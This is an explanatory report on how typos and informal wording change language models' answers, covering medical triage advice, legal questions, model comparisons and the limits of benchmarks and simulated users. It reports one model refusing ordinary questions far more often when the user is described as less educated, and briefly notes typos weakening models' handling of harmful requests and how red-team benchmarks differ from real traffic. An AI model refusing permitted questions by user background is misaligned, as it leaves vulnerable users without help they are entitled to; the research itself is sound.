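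## Does messy input change health advice, legal answers or safety?

Typos and emotional wording can change a model's advice on whether a patient should stay home or see a doctor. The changes go in both directions, so average accuracy can stay the same while individual patients get different advice. There is much less evidence on legal questions.

### Edits to patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested how models advise patients when only the style of a message or the patient's gender changes. The MIT-led team took 147 posts from a Reddit forum for medical questions and 61 questions with invented records of cancer patients. They edited each in nine ways: typos, extra spaces, all lowercase, all capitals, exclamation marks, uncertain language, colorful language, swapped gender and removed gender. For example, "I've developed a rash"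 became "I think I've developed a rash" in the uncertain version and "Oh god, I've developed a rash" in the colorful one.

The typo program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions in the text, which would affect about one in seven five-letter words. It picked the letters at random ("feWw" for "few"), so its errors look less natural than MulTypo's.

GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered the messages. Llama 3 8B then recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage the problem at home, to visit a clinician, or to get a test, referral or other resource. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the advice changed after an edit than when a model received the same message twice.

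| Edit | Home-care advice changed | Changed to "stay home" | Wrongly changed to "stay home" | Visit advice changed | Visit no longer advised | Visit wrongly no longer advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

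The "wrongly" columns cover only the messages for which clinicians had supplied an answer, which were about 80% of the cancer questions and 60% of the Reddit posts.

In the paper, the edits raised changes towards staying home by an average of 4.6 points, and wrong ones by 4.1 points. Its nine separate results average slightly less, at 3.8 and 3.6. For typos alone, changes towards staying home rose by 1.0 point with a margin of error of 2.6, so there may have been no rise. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that the edits raised suggestions to self-manage by 7 to 9 percent. That overstates the result, because the paper's figure of about 7 points counts changes in either direction.

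After most edits, women saw more changes than men in advice about visits, and the models more often wrongly stopped recommending that they come in. Home-care advice changed more often for men, but the models more often wrongly told women than men to stay home. When the edit added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

The researchers also removed the gender markers and had each model guess the patient's gender. They found similar gaps between the patients a model took for women and those it took for men. But even the best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time, so these gaps reflect how models treat certain kinds of message more than how they treat women.

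All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

### Would doctors change their advice too?

A doctor might reasonably respond differently when the tone of a message changes, because a patient who reports "some difficulty swallowing" may have a milder problem than one who reports "difficulty swallowing". In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore compared five models with ten doctors. They changed the tone of the messages or the patient's gender but did not test typos. The correct answer for each case was the majority view of three doctors who read the original version.

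The table shows accuracy on the original messages and its average change after an edit in cases where the doctors' majority advice stayed the same.

| Reader | Accuracy on originals | Change after edits, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 90.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

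The comparison favors the doctors because their own votes set the correct answers and the last column includes only cases where their majority advice was stable. Even so, models changed their advice when most doctors saw no reason to. Models with similar scores on the original messages can also lose very different amounts on the altered ones, as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 did.

Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and the edits often strengthened this tendency, whereas in the earlier study they tended to reduce care. The direction of the effect can also vary between messages. When one patient sounded less sure about the cause of a stomach ache, all five models began recommending tests or other resources that the doctors considered unnecessary. When a cancer patient reported "some" difficulty swallowing and asked whether it was "likely" a side effect, four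 of the five stopped recommending both a visit and further resources, although the doctors still wanted both.

The gender results were weaker than in the earlier study. Most differences between female and male patients weren't significant, but MedGemma was less accurate for women when deciding whether they needed a visit.

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with medical students. Changes in tone and gender affected the models more than the students, while AI-written summaries of patient conversations changed the students' decisions more.

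### How accuracy can hide changed advice

In *The Medium is the Message*, the overall accuracy of the advice did not change after the edits, even though the advice more often wrongly reduced care. Suppose typos cause a model to make 40 new mistakes among 1,000 patients and to correct 40 old ones. Its accuracy stays the same, but the model is more dangerous if the new mistakes keep people at home who need care and the old ones were unnecessary visits. Gourabathina told MIT News that failing to recommend a needed visit is much more harmful than recommending an unnecessary one.

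Accuracy did fall in a separate test, where the same four models diagnosed 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams. Typos lowered accuracy by 7.0 points when a model read the whole case and by 6.5 points when it questioned a simulated patient over several turns. These figures don't support Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that conversation makes the problem worse. Putting all the text in lowercase lowered accuracy on the whole cases by 7.7 points, slightly more than typos did. This is surprising because every word remains readable, and some of the loss may come from something else that the edited runs had in common.

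*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) compared the effects of everyday wording and false information on four small models. Each model answered 100 questions from each of three sets: biomedical research questions, medical exam questions, and tweets about Covid vaccines to classify by attitude. Replacing medical terms with everyday ones lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average, which could be due to chance. Putting a false health claim before the question lowered it by 7.2 points.

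The false claims stand in for users' mistaken beliefs, but the test may understate the effect of real ones. The researchers told the models the claims were unsupported, and a program chose them by matching words, so some had little to do with the question.

When the input included false claims, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers, but their accuracy fell by only 6 and 8 points, because many of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another or canceled each other out. Safety behavior can also shift in both directions. Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Typos Cause Harm?* that ordinary typos and rewording made several open models less consistent in how they handled harmful requests.

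### Misspelled, misheard and missing words

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) cites an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain typos. The study compared the effects of typos, sound-alike words ("decease" for "disease") and missing words, each at three levels of severity. Three models (a GPT model, a Llama model and the older BlueBERT) identified the emotion in tweets, sorted medical abstracts by disease or answered questions about medical notes. The tasks used health text, but none involved patients asking for advice.

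Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 results, and fell by more than half in 15. Those totals count several measures of performance separately. The next table uses one measure for each combination of model, task and severity.

| Edit | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
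| Missing words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Missing words did the most harm, causing all four of the largest losses. This fits the results for coding requests, where deleting a requirement usually did more damage than misspelling it.

Some of the improvements came only from how the test assigned its labels. One abstract described gallbladder cancer, and its official label was "digestive system disease". The model labeled the clean version a neoplasm (a tumor), which is medically reasonable but was scored as wrong. When the edits damaged words such as "cancer", the model chose the digestive label, which was scored as correct.

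### Legal questions

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that legal benchmarks are weak evidence of how well models help people without lawyers, because experts have already chosen and ordered the facts in the questions. About three quarters of civil cases in US state courts involve at least one person without a lawyer. In a survey, federal judges and court clerks reported that documents from people without lawyers are often hard to read, and often leave out important facts or make them hard to find in a long story. In an experiment with a mock online court, people without legal training were worse than lawyers at reporting the relevant details of the same events.

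To illustrate the problem, the researchers put a typo in every fourth, third or second word of 100 multiple-choice questions from law school exams. GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini generally did worse with more typos, though not always steadily, and their ranking changed. GPT-4.1 nano sometimes began its answer by noting a likely typo, even though the prompt asked only for the answer.

The researchers say this evidence is far from definitive. All three models are small and come from one company, and even the lowest typo rate is far higher than in ordinary typing. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Some typos may also have changed the meaning. In the published example, "on demand" became "no demand", and a word like "no" can change the answer to a legal question.

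A second test added irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery, which also tended to lower scores. A real account of an eviction would contain distracting details that sound relevant, so it might be harder to handle. Neither test removed any facts, although omissions are one of the main problems judges report.

### Who bears the losses

Most studies imitate the writing of groups of users instead of recruiting people from those groups, so there is more evidence about writing styles than about the people who write that way.

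Language learners are a partial exception, because Reusens and colleagues studied real non-native speakers. Khullar and colleagues also used messages from real users, and estimate that writing Indian languages in Roman letters could cause nearly 2 million extra errors in judging how urgent health messages are. Zhou and colleagues argue that learners also lose time, because a worse first reply means more corrections. They tested only first replies, so the lost time is an inference.

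For people with little schooling, the measured effect of wording alone is small. In *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (2026), Jin, Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rewrite medical exam questions in simple and slightly vague language. GPT-5.4 mini answered 82.4% of the rewritten questions correctly, compared with 83.4% when the original questions came with instructions to reason systematically. This was the only significant difference between two styles, and part of it may come from the added instructions. The researchers warn that results from synthetic styles don't show what real groups experience.

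Information about the user can matter more. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) left the questions unchanged and put a short biography of the user before each one. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or limited English. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography. The biographies were partly caricatures, and these are old models. Spelling or grammar that suggests a similar background might have a similar effect, but this experiment didn't test that.

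The evidence is weakest for disabled and distressed users. In *The Medium is the Message*, programs added typos and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English or little experience with technology, and uncertain language to represent anxious patients. Joshi suggests that people who are ill, tired or cognitively impaired may leave words out. If so, they could face larger losses than people who only misspell words, since missing words caused the largest losses in Joshi's study. None of these experiments collected messages from people with dyslexia, movement disorders or acute distress, so the size of these users' losses is unknown.

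## Which models lose the most?

No type of model reliably loses the most accuracy on messy input. Larger models often lose slightly less to typos than smaller ones from the same family, but instruction tuning, reasoning and newer releases don't consistently increase or reduce the loss. A model that scores high on clean input can still lose a lot, and which model loses the most can depend on whether researchers measure the drop in points or as a percentage of the clean-input score.

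### Forty-one models on one task

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* compares 41 open models with 135 million to 9 billion parameters. For the typo test, each model sorted 500 short voice-assistant requests into 60 categories, such as "alarm query", before and after a program added one random set of typos. The study focuses on the 28 models that scored above 30% on the clean requests, and its text gives exactly how much typos lowered the scores of four of them.

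Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean score, 71.8%, but it lost about nine times as much to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers describe the losses as percentage points, but they are probably percentages of the clean score. Each of the 500 requests is worth 0.2 points, so a drop can be 1.2 or 1.4 points but not 1.3. The figures do fit relative drops. For example, Qwen2-7B-Instruct got 359 clean requests right, and 42 fewer would be a relative drop of 11.7%. The table shows the score on misspelled requests under each reading.

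| Model | Clean score | Reported loss | Score with typos, if the loss is in points | Score with typos, if the loss is relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4 | 1.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2 | 6.9 | 57.3 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8 | 11.7 | 60.1 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 38.4 |

The study recommends Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for messages with many typos. If the losses are in points, that model beats Qwen2-7B-Instruct on misspelled requests by only one point, or five requests, which could easily be chance. If the losses are relative, Qwen2-7B-Instruct does better on those requests despite its much larger loss.

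The researchers warn that a different set of typos might give different results. The requests average only seven words, so one typo can fall in the word that identifies the category. The smallest loss among 28 models is probably also partly luck. But random variation can be small. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its tests on Korean exam questions with two more random sets of errors, and no score varied by more than 0.6 points.

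In the 41-model study, typos lowered scores more than the other edits did. Swapping neighboring words lowered scores by about 2 on average, and removing punctuation had almost no effect. Converting the text to lowercase changed none of the 28 scores, probably because the requests were already lowercase.

### Differences between families

*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested 12 open models on multiple-choice questions with typos in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. The table shows results for MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question. Guessing would score 25%, so the last column divides each model's drop in score by its lead over 25%.

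| Model | Parameters | Clean score | Drop in points, 10% typos | Drop in points, 50% typos | Share of lead over guessing lost, 50% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Instruct | 1B | 46.0 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 26% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 49.6 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 20% |
| Gemma 2 Instruct | 2B | 56.9 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 14% |
| Phi-3.5-mini Instruct | 4B | 68.7 | 2.8 | 10.6 | 24% |
| Gemma | 7B | 61.8 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9% |
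| Gemma Instruct | 7B | 50.2 | 1.5 | 6.6 | 26% |
| Mistral | 7B | 59.1 | 1.7 | 6.4 | 19% |
| Mistral Instruct | 7B | 59.6 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 63.4 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8B | 68.0 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 17% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 13B | 53.1 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 22% |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 76.9 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 13% |

At the lowest typo rate, the models lost between 0.8 and 2.8 points, so the choice of model made little difference. The differences grew with more typos, and Phi-3.5-mini lost three times as many points as the 7B Gemma model.

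On MUSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, Phi-4 had the largest drop, from 50.1% to 40.3%, but on MMLU with heavy typos it lost slightly less than Llama 3.1 Instruct. Kodavali and Singh suggest that the Phi models are fragile because their training relied on synthetic and filtered text, which contains few errors, but they didn't test this explanation.

### How the measure changes the answer

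Phi-3.5-mini lost nearly twice as many points as the 1B Llama model, but the Llama model lost a slightly larger share of its margin above random guessing.

The same problem affects the coding results of Kim and colleagues, who replaced full reports with short, realistic requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9% (8.0 points, or 15%) and MiniMax M3 from 34.1% to 30.1% (4.0 points, or 12%). DeepSeek's loss is twice as large in points but only about a quarter larger as a percentage. Of the seven models, MiniMax M3 lost the fewest points, while MiMo V2.5 Pro had the smallest percentage drop, at 10%.

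DeepSeek V4 Pro still solved more of the short requests than any other model tested. For someone choosing a model, the score on messy input therefore matters more than the size of the drop.

Scores near chance can hide losses. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, 11 of the 12 models in *LANTERN* scored between 24% and 34% on clean text. With typos in half the words, their scores moved in no clear direction, and the 8B Llama 3.1 base model's score rose from 28.6% to 30.8%.

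Two small Gemma models scored higher on MMLU-Pro with typos than without, rising from 7.4% to 22.2% and from 9.4% to 28.9%. Kodavali and Singh describe them as the most robust on this test, but a fault in the clean run, such as a failure to read the models' answers, is a more likely explanation than a benefit from typos. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, and both clean scores are below the roughly 10% expected from guessing.

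When a model's score is high, a small drop can also mean a large relative increase in errors. In the Harvard experiments by Liu and colleagues, the heaviest typos lowered GPT-5.2's math score by only 5.8 points, but its share of wrong answers almost tripled, from 3.2% to 9.0%. Llama-3-8B lost over three times as many points, yet its share of wrong answers didn't quite double.

A test may also be so easy for a strong model that typos rarely change its answers. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on school math and harder algebra. Keyboard errors lowered its score by 1 point on school math, from 92%, and by 6 points on algebra, from 68%. Swapped letters did more damage on school math, lowering the score by 13 points, compared with 8 on algebra. Each test had only 100 questions, and even harmless filler words lowered the algebra score by 4 points, so these results are inconclusive.

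### Size

Most studies that compare models of different sizes from the same family find that the larger ones cope slightly better with typos. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models usually lost a smaller share of their score, though the number of points lost did not fall steadily with size.

Romanou and colleagues found a clearer pattern, with larger models losing fewer points. They tested several word-level edits, including typos, extra spaces and split words, and recorded the drop from the most damaging one on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks. The average drop was 9.3 points for Qwen3 4B, 8.5 for the 8B version and 7.5 for the 32B version. For Llama 3.1, it was 9.4 points at 8B and 7.1 at 70B. Making a model about eight times larger therefore reduced the drop by only about 2 points. Ordinary typing should cause smaller drops, because these figures use the worst edit for each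 benchmark and the typo generator was set to alter about half the words.

Across model families, size is a poor guide to which models lose the most. In *LANTERN*, the 13B Llama 2 model lost more points to heavy typos than either 2B Gemma model. Kodavali and Singh cite Gemma as a case where the larger model coped better, but their 7B Gemma models are from an earlier generation than the 2B ones, so size isn't the only difference.

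Typos also make very large models less accurate. The Korean study found that errors in the letters that make up syllables lowered the scores of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, and did more harm than missing spaces.

Larger models may not have the same advantage with other kinds of messy input. Han and colleagues found that larger models tended to do worse on questions with parts in different languages than on those in a single language, while small models often did better on the mixed questions.

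### Instruction tuning and reasoning

Instruction tuning raises most scores on clean text but has no consistent effect on how many points models lose to typos. *LANTERN* includes four pairs of base and tuned models. At the highest typo rate, the tuned versions of Gemma 2 and Mistral lost fewer points than their base versions, while the tuned versions of the 7B Gemma and 8B Llama models lost more. Zhao and colleagues found that tuned models often lost at least as many points as base models.

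Kodavali and Singh report that tuned models were more robust on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions. But for this test they changed the instructions instead of adding typos, for example by replacing a ban on commas with a ban on semicolons, so the results don't show how the models handle messy writing.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Typos hurt GPT-5.4 more in reasoning mode in tests by Zhu and colleagues, while Romanou and colleagues found that asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step helped slightly. Its average drop from typos, missing small words and extra spaces shrank from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Another model, used as a judge, rated Claude's written reasoning as worse when the input contained these errors.

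A larger drop with reasoning doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 100 math problems with and without an instruction to reason step by step:

| GPT-4o | Clean | Swapped letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 42% | 40% | 2 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

With reasoning, the drop was ten times as large, but the model also solved 30 more of the misspelled problems. GPT-5.4's larger losses need another explanation, because its average scores on clean input were almost the same in both modes.

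Limits on answer length can also make reasoning models look fragile. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had the largest loss quoted in the 41-model study, but that test allowed only 20 tokens per answer. A smaller DeepSeek model scored zero even on clean requests, because its reasoning used up all 20 tokens. If typos made the 7B model reason for longer, some of its loss may have come from answers being cut off.

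### Training languages

Models trained on both languages generally seem to lose less on messages that mix them. When Mohamed and colleagues put Arabic nouns into English text, the Arabic model Allam lost 3 points, while the other models with 3 to 8 billion parameters lost 7 to 11. Multilingual search models also lost less than an English-centered one on queries that mixed English and Chinese.

The evidence on typos is harder to interpret. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, OLMo, which was trained mostly in English, had a relative drop of 5.9% in Bengali, compared with 17.5% for the multilingual Qwen models. Qwen still did better in Bengali, scoring 31.6 with typos, while OLMo averaged only 20.3 on clean text. In Russian, where OLMo started from a higher score, its relative drop was the largest of the three model families.

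Llama 3.3 70B's score on Chinese school math fell from 94% to 64% with what Zhu and colleagues call keyboard errors. Their program replaced characters with neighbors in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters for computers. People typing Chinese usually enter the sounds of words and choose from a list, so they make different mistakes, and the drop is probably weak evidence of how the model handles real users' typos.

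### Newer models

Newer models don't reliably lose less. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost far less than its predecessor in the 41-model study, but other comparisons show little change. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B lost an average of 7.5 points to the worst word-level edits, slightly more than the 7.1 lost by Llama 3.1 70B. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost slightly more than GPT-4o to keyboard errors and slightly less to swapped letters.

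Advanced models of a similar age can also differ. The worst word-level edits lowered GPT-5's score by 9.3 points, about as much as the 8B Llama model's, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5. In a separate test, rewording the questions lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points and no other model's by more than 1.2. Part of GPT-5's loss may therefore reflect general inconsistency rather than trouble with messy text. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and only once per question, so they couldn't separate the effect of the edits from random variation.

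The order can reverse with a different kind of edit. When the researchers added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, GPT-5 lost 0.8 points in the worst case, while the 8B Llama model lost 21.6.

None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The closest evidence on typos from the same companies' leading models comes from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. For split conversations, it comes from models such as GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. These older results don't show how much the current models lose, because losses can change sharply between generations, as they did for Qwen.

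## Why do clean benchmarks miss the gap, and what test would show it?

Most benchmarks contain few of the messages that cause models trouble, and a single overall score hides how much worse models do on them. Tests with simulated users are similarly weak, because the simulators usually write more clearly and give more information than people do. A better test would use clean and messy versions of the same tasks and weight the results by how often each kind of message occurs in real traffic.

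### What editing and averaging hide

Benchmark writers remove unclear items because a program can only mark a question that has one defensible answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, had volunteers label new pairs of sentences and kept a pair only if every label matched the intended one and nobody had flagged it. That suited their purpose, but the resulting test can't show what a model does with an unclear message. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which describes a method for testing AI systems, warns that a set made only of polished expert questions will miss important failures. Its test sets include very lightly edited questions from places where people really ask them.

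Most benchmarks also use one wording per task, so their scores can't separate a model's knowledge of the answer from its ability to handle that wording. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a test of reasoning about tables, presents each item in 35 ways. A model that succeeds on only one version scores about 3% for the item.

Adding noise to a clean benchmark can miss the drop in accuracy if the items are easy to guess. In MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradictions often contain words such as "not", so a model can sometimes answer from the second sentence alone. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun, the models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their accuracy above chance. On ANLI, whose items people wrote to fool strong models, they kept only 14% to 29%. How robust a model looks can therefore depend on the benchmark. Deleting every noun is far harsher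 than bad typing, but cues like "not" could also make typos look harmless.

Averages hide losses on uncommon messages. If fragments make up 5% of a test, a 20-point drop on them lowers the overall score by only 1 point. Averages can also hide differences between groups of users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people ask a shop's AI agent to change or return orders. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants overall, but 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates for those two groups were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were that age. The participants wrote their own messages, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap comes from wording.

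Finally, a test that stops after the first reply contains no follow-ups, although these are common in longer conversations.

### How simulated users differ from people

Tests with several turns usually use simulated users. *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents for airlines and shops, described its simulated messages as "open-ended and natural-sounding."

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* by having 451 people play the customer in the benchmark's 165 tasks. They compared the people with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of the GPT-4o simulator's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49%. A person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulator often gave a full name, an email address,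 an order number and a date.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Its success rates were lower with four models trained to imitate people, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following the task instructions. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. The rates also depend on an automatic check of the final database, but people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful.

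Simulated users don't always make a task easier than real people do. Seshadri and colleagues used 18 shop tasks, grouped by how often a GPT-4o agent had completed them in five runs with a simulated user. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed in those runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five. Part of the rise from 0% to 30.8% is probably selection, since the agent might have succeeded on a sixth run with the same simulator. The choice of simulator also affects the score. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

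The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. A team that relies on simulators may therefore spend its time fixing the agent's execution and overlook misunderstandings.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave seven simulators the tasks from about 1,000 real conversations. The table shows five of the simulators, and its last column comes from an automatic grammar checker.

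| User | Messages per conversation | Words per conversation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 7.0 | 150 | 9.2 |
| UserLM | 7.4 | 90 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.0 | 418 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.3 | 309 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 659 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona | 7.0 | 2,102 | 6.5 |

UserLM comes closest overall, but its developers trained it on WildChat, which also supplied some of the real conversations. GPT-5.2 matched the human error rate while writing more than four times as many words. Since grammar checkers flag more than typing errors, GPT-5.2 and the humans may have made different kinds of mistakes. Simulated users also gave much more positive feedback and disclosed more about themselves than real users did.

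Instructing simulated users to write less carefully doesn't solve the problem. In *AutoSim* (2026), a simulated search user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. The researchers asked for terse messages and supplied real examples, but a classifier could still tell real sessions from simulated ones with an AUC of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Simulated users don't always write more than real ones. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated and real customers wrote about the same number of words per message, although the simulated ones were polite twice as often.

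A simulator can also produce believable messages but in the wrong proportions. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe how the user behaved in each of 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations. It then grouped similar descriptions and compared how often each group occurred among real and simulated users, using a measure that is 0 when the proportions are identical. Two samples of real users differed by 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The closest of 24 simulators differed from real users by 0.246 for coding and 0.411 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest for coding, rarely reproduced terse, businesslike users and added too many greetings and thanks.

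Simulated users also differ from real ones in when they give information. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a judging model compared 998 real messages with a language model's reconstructions of them and found that they differed most in how they paced information. A simulator that states everything at the start leaves out the gaps in information that a test of follow-ups is supposed to contain.

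### When the simulator changes the result

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, show how an easy simulator can hide a difference that people notice. They trained copies of a small assistant in conversation with different simulators. One simulator was a model told to role-play a user, and another had learned from real WildChat messages. Judging models then scored the assistants out of 100:

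| Simulator used in the test | Original assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with learned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Learned from real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-playing simulator. But when 283 people tried pairs of assistants on writing tasks, they preferred the one trained with the learned user 57.3% of the time. The assistant trained with the role-playing user had gained 20 points in the role-playing test, but people preferred it to the original only 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable improvement.

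Tests of simulators can also miss faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately spoiled a simulator in ten ways, such as by making it approve broken work, forget requirements or favor one agent. They counted a fault as detected if any one measure in a set fell. Three existing sets of quality measures each detected five or six of the faults, and a fourth detected none. All four missed the favoritism. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they designed it after finding these gaps.

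Claims about real users therefore still need testing with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. The report should state whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators.

### Safety tests and ordinary questions

Safety benchmarks mostly contain openly harmful requests, which look little like everyday messages. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chats. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.19 to each other, compared with 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real queries. A second method, based on shared words, gave almost the same figures.

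Some of this difference must come from topic, since harmful requests resemble each other more than they resemble questions about homework or recipes, however people word them. Kaur also notes that the real queries represent ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. It does show that a perfect score on them is weak evidence about ordinary messages, such as a misspelled question about symptoms. A model can pass a test that leaves out the messages that cause a failure, however often that failure happens in use.

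### Remembered test items

A model may have seen a public test question and its answer during training. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization as near-exact recall that typically survives only small changes in form. A typo could break that recall and lower the score, even if the model has no trouble with typos in new questions.

*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives an example without any typos. A model that had memorized too much of its training data scored 76.4% on the school math problems in GSM8K, but averaged 72.4% when the researchers added short, harmless opening phrases. That was 1.7 points below a normal model's score, although it had beaten the normal model on the unaltered prompts.

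A drop on reworded questions doesn't prove memorization, though. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two small models did worse on paraphrased science questions, which either memorization or sensitivity to wording could explain. *LastingBench* (2025) also rewrites questions to contradict the original, so that the old answer is wrong. A model that still gives the old answer is probably recalling it.

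Memorization could also have the opposite effect, if a model recognizes a damaged question and answers from memory. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for this in 80 comparisons between items whose source text was in a public training collection and items whose source text was not. Only seven comparisons showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. They also tested eight models on 368 new items based on Wikipedia text from after September 1, 2026. With the nouns deleted, all eight did better on items with MNLI's usual cues than on items written without them. Guessable cues can therefore make a model look robust even when it has never seen the questions. This evidence covers deleted words in sentence inference, so it doesn't rule out memorization in typo tests on GSM8K.

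New questions are the best protection. With an old benchmark, a researcher can add a clean rewording as a third version. Suppose a model scores 90% on the original questions, 86% on clean rewordings and 84% on the same rewordings with typos. The typos account for only 2 of the 6 lost points.

### Building a better test

The first step is to label a sample of recent logs and calculate the share of each message type. The types must not overlap, so a misspelled fragment needs either its own category or a rule that assigns it to one. The shares need regular updates because traffic changes. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* aims to keep about 65% of its test prompts fixed between rounds and replace the rest, so that results can be compared over time. It also keeps the prompts private so that developers can't tune their models to them.

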